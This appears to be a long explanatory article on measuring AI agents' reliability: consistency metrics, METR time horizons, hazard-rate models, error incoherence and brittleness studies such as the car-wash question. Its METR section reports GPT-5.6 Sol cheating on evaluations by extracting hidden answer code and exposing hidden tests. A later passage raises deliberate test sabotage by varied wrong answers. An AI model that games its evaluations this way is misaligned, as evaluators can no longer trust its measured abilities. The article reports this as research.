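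People also made mistakes on these questions. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered every seed correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' 96% to 98%. The 90.8% cannot be compared with the models' 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers. The exam shows that leading models are not perfectly consistent on easy questions, but it does not show that they are less reliable than people.

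The exam has only 136 families, so small differences in rank mean little. If each family counts as a pass or fail, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

### How to measure an agent's reliability

Humanity's First Exam uses single questions so that tools and harnesses don't affect the results. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested agents instead, in work published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used two benchmarks:

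- GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. People typically solve more than 90% of them.
- τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

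Each of 15 models attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which removed deliberate randomness but left other sources of variation.

Their measure of consistent results, outcome consistency, starts from p̂, the share of the five attempts that succeeded on a task:

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail. With four successes and one failure, p̂ is 0.8 and the task scores 0.36. With three successes, it scores only 0.04. System A would score 1, and so would an agent that failed every task every time. System B's true value is 0.64, but estimates from five attempts would average about 0.71, because all five will sometimes succeed by luck.

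Agents can also reach the same result in different ways, which makes them harder to audit. The researchers compare how often an agent uses each type of action and, separately, the order of its actions. To score the order, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, divide by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the result from 1. If an agent searches, reads and calculates in one attempt, then reads, searches and calculates in another, the pair scores 1 for the choice of actions because both attempts use the same ones. It scores 0.33 for order because turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two substitutions. Another measure, resource consistency, covers cost and time. An agent scores e^−0.5, or 0.61, if the standard deviation of its costs is half their average.

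Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% after a change scores 0.9. The changes were reworded instructions, differently formatted data, and tool faults such as timeouts, which occurred with 20% probability.

Predictability requires a statement of confidence, so the researchers asked each agent after every task how sure it was, from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, they group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

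calibration = 1 − Σ (nᵦ/N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. An agent can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. That ability is called discrimination, and it is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

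Take two agents that each get 70% of tasks right. One states 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is a perfect 1, but its confidence gives a user no help in deciding which answers to check. The other states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration is only 0.875, but it separates every success from every failure. The Brier score takes both qualities into account:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

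In this formula, c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first agent scores 0.79 and the second 0.97. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and this Brier score.

The researchers calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the share of tasks on which it broke a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98.

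### What improved and what barely did

Rabanser and colleagues found clear progress in two areas. Recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, were better calibrated than earlier ones. The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and their remaining violations were mostly of low or medium severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

Calibration improved from a low starting point. On τ-bench, every model was severely overconfident, and only newer Claude models showed modest improvement. Calibration was better on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

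Outcome consistency was low in all the models and had improved little. Agents chose similar types of action from one attempt to the next, but the order of those actions varied much more. Cost and computing time also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

Agents' confidence scores also remained a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong. On GAIA, most models' confidence scores were somewhat informative, but newer models did no better than older ones and some did worse. On τ-bench, newer models had generally improved, yet most models' confidence scores were still no more useful than random numbers for deciding which answers to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company that has people check only an agent's least confident answers would therefore miss many mistakes.

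The models' robustness depended on what had changed. Most coped well with faults and new formats, but some did much worse on the GAIA benchmark when given reworded instructions.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. But the evidence for a plateau has limits. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, each one is worth almost four percentage points. The safety results depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The newest model tested came out in May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

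The temperature setting could also have hidden some improvement in consistency over time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change the temperature, so the researchers ran them at their default settings. Their outputs may therefore have been more random than those of the other models, and all the reasoning models tested were released in December 2024 or later. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the rest, although their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

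### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability will still need to be measured separately from accuracy as models improve. They say separate measurement would be unnecessary only at perfect accuracy, because a model that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by stating 100% confidence every time. They expect agents to remain below perfect accuracy because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. They add that a model can score well on a benchmark and still do much worse after a minor change to its input.

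The pass^k formula can be used to test the claim about perfect accuracy. For a given average success rate on one attempt, pass^k is highest when a system behaves like System A and lowest when it behaves like System B. The table shows both limits for 4 attempts and for 100 attempts, as when 100 customers make the same request.

| Average on one attempt | Possible pass^4 | Possible pass^100 |
|---|---|---|
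| 90% | 65.6% to 90% | under 0.01% to 90% |
| 99% | 96.1% to 99% | 36.6% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% to 99.9% | 90.5% to 99.9% |

The objection is partly right, because the range narrows as accuracy rises. At 99% accuracy, someone who needs four successes in a row learns little from measuring consistency separately. But if they need a hundred in a row, the average doesn't show whether the system will manage this 37% or 99% of the time. High accuracy makes a separate measure of reliability redundant only when a task is repeated few enough times, and companies repeat the tasks they automate many times. Long tasks require even more reliability, because errors can add up over many steps.

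In Humanity's First Exam, the leading models averaged at least 96% on one attempt, but their family scores were more than ten points lower on average. Near-perfect accuracy had not removed the problem, at least on questions selected for causing mistakes. But GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, which is some evidence that capability and reliability improve together when the tasks stay the same.

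The reply about harder benchmarks is weaker. A new benchmark doesn't make an old task harder, and a company that wants an agent to process simple refunds has no reason to care how it performs on research mathematics. If models reach 99.999% on those refunds, the company's problem is largely solved. The reply works better as a claim about how people use improved systems. If they respond to each improvement by giving agents harder work, agents will do much of that work at accuracies where two systems with the same average can behave very differently.

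The point about minor changes is stronger, because a score of 100% on a benchmark shows only that a model succeeded on those tasks, in that wording and with those tools. Reliability would be redundant only if the model got the same score under all the conditions it will meet in use. Someone could define capability to include this, but the objection would then be true by definition. Evaluators would still have to test the model repeatedly and under changed conditions to find out whether it was capable.

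## How errors add up over long tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time regardless of what happened before, and one mistake ruins the result. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts, so the chance of finishing correctly is again 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The same agent would finish a 69-step task correctly about half the time. To finish the 100-step task correctly 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

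Few real tasks are this unforgiving. People make mistakes throughout a long project and still complete it, because they notice and fix many of the mistakes.

### When repair works

Suppose the agent checks every step, notices 90% of its mistakes and corrects 90% of those it notices. It then corrects 81% of its mistakes, so its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.19%. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 36.6% to 82.7%.

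Checking can also do damage. If the agent wrongly "corrects" 1% of the steps it got right, its error rate per step becomes 1.18% and its chance of completing the task falls to 30.5%, which is worse than with no checking at all. In general,

error rate after checking = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)f

where e is the original error rate, d is the share of mistakes the agent notices, r is the share of those it corrects, and f is the share of correct steps it spoils. With the numbers above, checking helps only if f is below about 0.8%.

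To recover from a mistake, an agent needs some sign of it, such as a failed test or an error message, and a way to undo it. A coding agent can restore an earlier version of a file, but it can't take back an email. Later steps may depend on the mistake, so an agent that notices it 30 steps late may have to redo all 30, and the harness may stop it before it finishes. The agent also reads its own earlier output, so an unnoticed mistake can mislead it at every later step.

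In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found that models had become much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. In such settings an agent has few signs that it has made a mistake, so d is low. Developers have long since replaced the models in the study, so the transcripts are better evidence of where repair is difficult than of how well current agents manage it.

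### How METR measures the length of tasks

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks its results, explains that METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and averages their successful times. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

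chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human working time, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an even chance of success. The 80% time horizon, where the predicted odds of success are four to one, is T₅₀ × 4^(−1/β).

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task by METR's definition is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

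### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. This chance is called the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate makes success decline as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

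chance of success = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent's horizon for a success rate p is the length of task it completes at that rate, and it equals T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

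The model is the independent-steps calculation in continuous form. Ord argues that if it fits, tasks probably consist of many parts that must all succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. It fitted his main example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fairly well. Claude had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the model's prediction given the noise in the data.

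The human results did not fit this model. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, where his model squares it.) People may be better at repairing mistakes. Ord also points out that mixing the results of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern.

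### A harder case: Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, fits the half-life model much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes.

One possible explanation is that the hazard rate falls during a task, for instance because most failures happen while the agent is working out what to do. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, came to favour this view after a reanalysis of METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter to the half-life model:

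chance of success = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, success falls faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and Ord withdrew his claim that agents probably have a constant hazard rate. Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because its estimated κ was similar to other agents' and so did not explain its unusually large gap between 50% and 80%.

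The gap could also come from differences between tasks, even if the hazard rate stays constant within each task. Suppose that an agent never fails on half the tasks of each length and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the other half. On 27-minute tasks, it succeeds every time on the first half and about 60% of the time on the second, or about 80% overall. On 289-minute tasks, it almost always fails on the second half, so it succeeds about 50% of the time overall. These results match Claude Opus 4.5's 80% and 50% horizons. A single half-life can't match both, because it would make all tasks of the same length equally hard.

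In METR's data, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent therefore falls between System A, which always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, and System B, which has the same chance of success on every task.

The explanation affects what an 80% horizon means for a user. If the hazard rate is the same for all tasks, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes means a one in five chance of failure on any 27-minute task. If the tasks differ as in the example, the agent never fails on half of them and fails about 40% of the time on the others. In that case, finding out which tasks the agent is unreliable on would help more than assigning shorter ones.

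### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Much useful work needs a success rate well above 80%, so readers may want to extend the curve to higher rates. The table shows how much the resulting estimates differ for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Assumption | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Ord's half-life model, from the 50% horizon alone | About 4 minutes |
| Half the tasks never fail, the rest have a 37-minute half-life | About 1 minute |
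| METR's type of curve, through the 50% and 80% horizons | About 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve, through the 50% and 80% horizons | About 2.5 seconds |

The last three assumptions all match the published horizons at 50% and 80%, but give answers that differ by a factor of about 26. None of the four answers was measured. A task that takes a person seven seconds is also a strange basis for judging an agent's reliability, since it could involve only reading a line and choosing a file. Ord makes a similar point about the two curves in METR's data generally, and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

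METR gives practical reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks could also easily distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program that rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

### What repeated attempts add

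*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that a horizon curve alone is not enough to distinguish a hazard rate that falls as a task goes on from differences between tasks. Any curve of METR's type with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. The ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), so this result applies to every agent with a ratio of one quarter or less, including Claude Opus 4.5.

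Repeated attempts can help to separate the two. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice on a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once on a 60-minute task of the same kind. The same holds for averages over many tasks, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. Evaluators can therefore measure how often two attempts at a task of one length both succeed (pass^2), then find the length at which single attempts succeed equally often. If the second length is twice the first, the result fits a constant hazard rate. A falling rate would make the second length more than twice the first, and a rising rate would make it less than twice.

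When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. The evidence suggested a rising rate for the five leading models on METR's original tasks. On METR's newer set of tasks, nine of the ten leading models appeared to have a rising rate in the main analysis, but none clearly did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that an agent's 50% horizon for succeeding on all four attempts was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

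A rising hazard rate could mean that mistakes accumulate and make later steps harder. It could equally mean that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than human working time, so that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard as a one-hour task. It isn't possible to tell which from METR's data, because no task appears in it at several lengths. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, although attempts that share a server fault would fail together. Zhao's work is a single-author preprint in which AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, so it needs independent checking. But the objection to inferring a falling hazard rate from the curve alone rests on well-established statistics, and Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

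### The latest horizons and METR's warnings

In January 2026 METR moved from its original 170 tasks to a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours on the new set, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

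There are too few long tasks to measure the best models well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human times are estimated instead of measured more often for long tasks than for short ones. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, so its apparent lead over earlier models could be much smaller or larger than the central estimate suggests.

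GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, made the problem worse by cheating. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

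METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The choice can have a very large effect because few tasks are long enough to show where the model stops succeeding. METR regards neither number as a reliable measure of what the model can do. According to The Decoder, METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

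Even a precise 50% horizon would not measure reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, objects that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. In the 2025 data, Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR's answer is reasonable about the speed of progress, but it doesn't establish how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time, which a company needs to know before it stops checking their work.

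On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

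### Long tasks in real work

METR's tasks are easier to score and more forgiving than most jobs. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too unrealistic to support conclusions about replacing workers, and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely limited and few tasks penalize mistakes. The last difference matters most for recovering from errors, because an agent that can try again after a mistake may do well on METR's tasks and still fail at work where the same mistake cannot be undone.

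OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, uses data from real research by the company's staff to estimate how often agents working alone succeed. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On the half-life model, a success rate of 46% should fall to about 21% when tasks become twice as long. A rate of 35% makes sense if some kinds of task are much easier for agents than others, as OpenAI found. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

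*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an essay by Ramez Naam, uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overestimate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The data support the point about current ability, since agents completed fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks when METR's graph put leading models at 16 hours or more. But progress was still fast, and in October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. OpenAI's tasks also differ in kind from METR's, and its figures are one company's estimates about work its staff chose to give to agents.

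### Whether mistakes become less systematic

A failure rate doesn't show whether an agent makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this during a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They divide a model's error into bias, its consistent tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance, the extent to which its answers differ between attempts:

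error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error incoherence". For example, suppose the right answer is 10 and error is the average squared distance from it. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but its answers average 10, so all its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. A third model that answers 10 and 16 equally often has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 0.5.

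Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related behaviour. On all the tests, the models' errors became less systematic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

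*The Hot Mess of AI* reports that the pattern remained after controlling for difficulty, which matters because harder questions usually take longer. Incoherence also rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same problem. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more coherent, but this effect was much smaller. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of an attempt that has already gone wrong.

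On easy tasks, larger models' errors were more systematic than smaller models' errors, but on hard tasks scale made no difference or made errors less systematic. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistency (variance).

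Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. These consistent results are compatible with unpredictable behaviour, because METR records only whether a run succeeded. An agent that fails the same task six times may have made six different mistakes.

Incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more accurate and more consistent. If a better model reduces bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, its total error falls from 10 to 2 but its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. A high score also doesn't rule out a consistent aim. Someone who wanted to sabotage a test could give a different wrong answer each time, and most of that error would count as variance. The results are therefore limited evidence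 in the dispute over whether AI failures will look more like accidents or like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

The method also needs a known right answer, such as a correct option or a set of software tests. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. The requirement also excludes much of the longest work people do, such as a year-long research project, where several results could be good and nobody can list them in advance.

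## How rewording, distractions and small changes cause failure

An extra detail or a new wording can make a brittle system fail, even on a short task. One common cause of brittleness is shortcut learning, in which a system comes to rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. The system does well until it meets cases where the cue no longer accompanies the right answer.

The Yale Review describes a neural network from 2018 that distinguished benign from malignant skin lesions in photographs with high accuracy. The network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared often in the training photographs of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones. The people who trained it didn't notice this at first.

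Suppose 90% of the photographs of malignant lesions and 10% of those of benign lesions include a ruler. A network that looked only for rulers would be right 90% of the time, both in training and on test photographs from the same collection. In a clinic that never uses rulers, it would call every cancer benign. Training strengthens whatever reduces errors, so it does not favor a real sign of cancer over a ruler that predicts the label equally well.

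### Irrelevant details

Language models can learn similar shortcuts from text. School arithmetic problems usually include only the numbers needed to solve them, so a model may learn to use every number it finds. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested for such shortcuts using GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, possibly because they had seen the originals in training.

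Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 percentage points for one model. This is weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks, because luck alone could produce a gap that large between the best and worst sets. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points.

Adding irrelevant details to maths problems cut the models' accuracy by up to 65%, much too large a drop to be luck. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count towards the total, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant detail, usually didn't help.

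Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Qu and Gomes (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, based mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers. They found that the model solves a word problem in four stages: it strips away the story, plans which operations to perform, fills in the numbers and calculates the result.

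To find where in a model distractions cause errors, researchers took problems that the model got wrong because of an irrelevant clause and paired each with a version that had a more neutral clause, which the model got right. They then copied the model's internal representation of the neutral version into its processing of the distracting one. Copying it at any layer up to 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it made almost no difference. The model therefore went wrong between those layers, where it plans the operations.

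Qu and Gomes also identified 297 attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text, that seemed to do this planning. With these heads switched off, the model solved only 2% of the problems it had previously got right, compared with 98% when the same number of other heads were switched off. Doubling the output of 134 heads that worked against the distraction corrected 51% of the failed problems, compared with 19% for a similar number of other heads. A model can therefore have an orderly method and still fail because a distraction disrupts one stage of it.

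Apple never released its irrelevant-detail questions, so later researchers have had to write their own, which makes their results hard to compare with Apple's. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% in accuracy when Bangla school problems contained two irrelevant details. *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models lost less accuracy than others, but their scores still fell by 14 to 20 percentage points. The best model in its tests was Qwen 3 8B, a small model.

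Newer and larger models seem to ignore some irrelevant details easily. In July 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (*The Model Says Walk*) added clauses such as "the couch has a light gray fabric cover" to everyday questions. Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points in each of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But a model is less likely to use a couch's colour in a calculation than the five small kiwis in Apple's problem, so these results don't show that the same models would solve every problem of that kind.

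### The car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the nearest car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to more models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose to walk. When each model tried ten times, only five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times. Perplexity's Sonar first chose to drive, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later attempts it repeated this argument but chose to walk.

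Li and colleagues investigated how the distance and the purpose of the trip each affected the answer in seven open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. Their score is

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. A positive score favours walking. They calculated it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance should matter for coffee. But if the need to bring the car settled a model's answer about the car wash, its score would favour driving by about the same amount at every distance.

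None of the models had such a steady score. In each of them, the car-wash scores changed with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores, but were lower by a roughly constant amount:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) + δ

Here δ is negative, so needing the car made driving more likely but did not decide the answer. For example, at 10 metres Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, and a score of 4.9 still means odds of about 134 to 1 in favour of walking. The model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

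Another test compared the influence of the distance and the goal. In the six models that failed the original question, changing the distance to 100 kilometres moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal to buying a coffee. But 100 kilometres is extreme, and with vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio was only 1.2 to 19, so Li and colleagues don't rely on the exact figures.

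The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, the right answer, in all six wordings of the question and at every distance. Its scores still followed the coffee pattern, and it was right only because it had little bias towards walking to begin with. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, the same model was right once in ten attempts.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

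A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash test without considering where the car is. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit changes the right answer. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Let p₁ be how often a model takes the precaution when it is necessary, and p₂ how often it takes the same precaution when it is not. Then

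selectivity = p₁ − p₂

A model that always answers "drive" has p₁ and p₂ both equal to 1, so its selectivity is 0. The table gives results for five of the ten models. The last column covers the 16 pairs that resemble the car wash problem because something has to be at the destination.

| | Precaution when necessary | Precaution when unnecessary | Selectivity | Right on car-wash type, when necessary |
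|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 | |

Some strong models had therefore stopped making the original mistake by July 2026, while GPT-5.4 still made it about half the time. All ten models took unnecessary precautions more often than they missed necessary ones. A test made up only of questions like the car wash one would not have shown this. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but the comparison favors the raters because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

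*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request included numbers that made it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the impossible premise most often, in 54.8% of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models did so in less than 30% of cases. Models did worse as the requests contained more numbers. As with Humanity's First Exam, the researchers selected questions that caused failures, so the scores don't show how common the mistake is in ordinary use.

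The models often failed to apply knowledge they already had. GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and helped with the impossible plan anyway in 21.7% of cases. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four other models and asked about the underlying fact without the plan. More than 90% of the answers were correct, so more knowledge would not have fixed most of these failures.

### The same task in another form

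Presenting the same facts differently can change the result, as it did when Rabanser and colleagues reworded agents' instructions. A user may also give the facts over several messages. If a model answers before it has them all, it has to guess the rest, and a wrong guess can cause errors later in the conversation, as an early mistake can in a long task.

Language is another such change, and Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, isolated its effect by making models play against themselves. Two copies of the same model played a game with the same rules and board, but each received its instructions in a different one of eight languages. If language made no difference, neither copy should have had an advantage. The researchers ran 518,400 games with three open models of about four billion parameters, and measured each language's margin:

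margin = (wins − losses) / games

English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest. In noughts and crosses, Google's Gemma 4 had an average margin of 0.25 in English and −0.22 in German, so in German it lost 22 more games per hundred than it won. When Gemma received German instructions but reasoned in English, its margin rose to 0.20, so most of the weakness came from reasoning in German rather than from reading the instructions.

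Qwen and Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, also mentioned and applied the known winning strategy for the game of Nim much less often in Arabic and Hebrew than in other languages. Gemma's play varied least between languages, even though it had the lowest average score on a multilingual knowledge test. Cheng and colleagues didn't test any leading models, so the size of the effect in those is unknown.

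### Ambiguous questions and human mistakes

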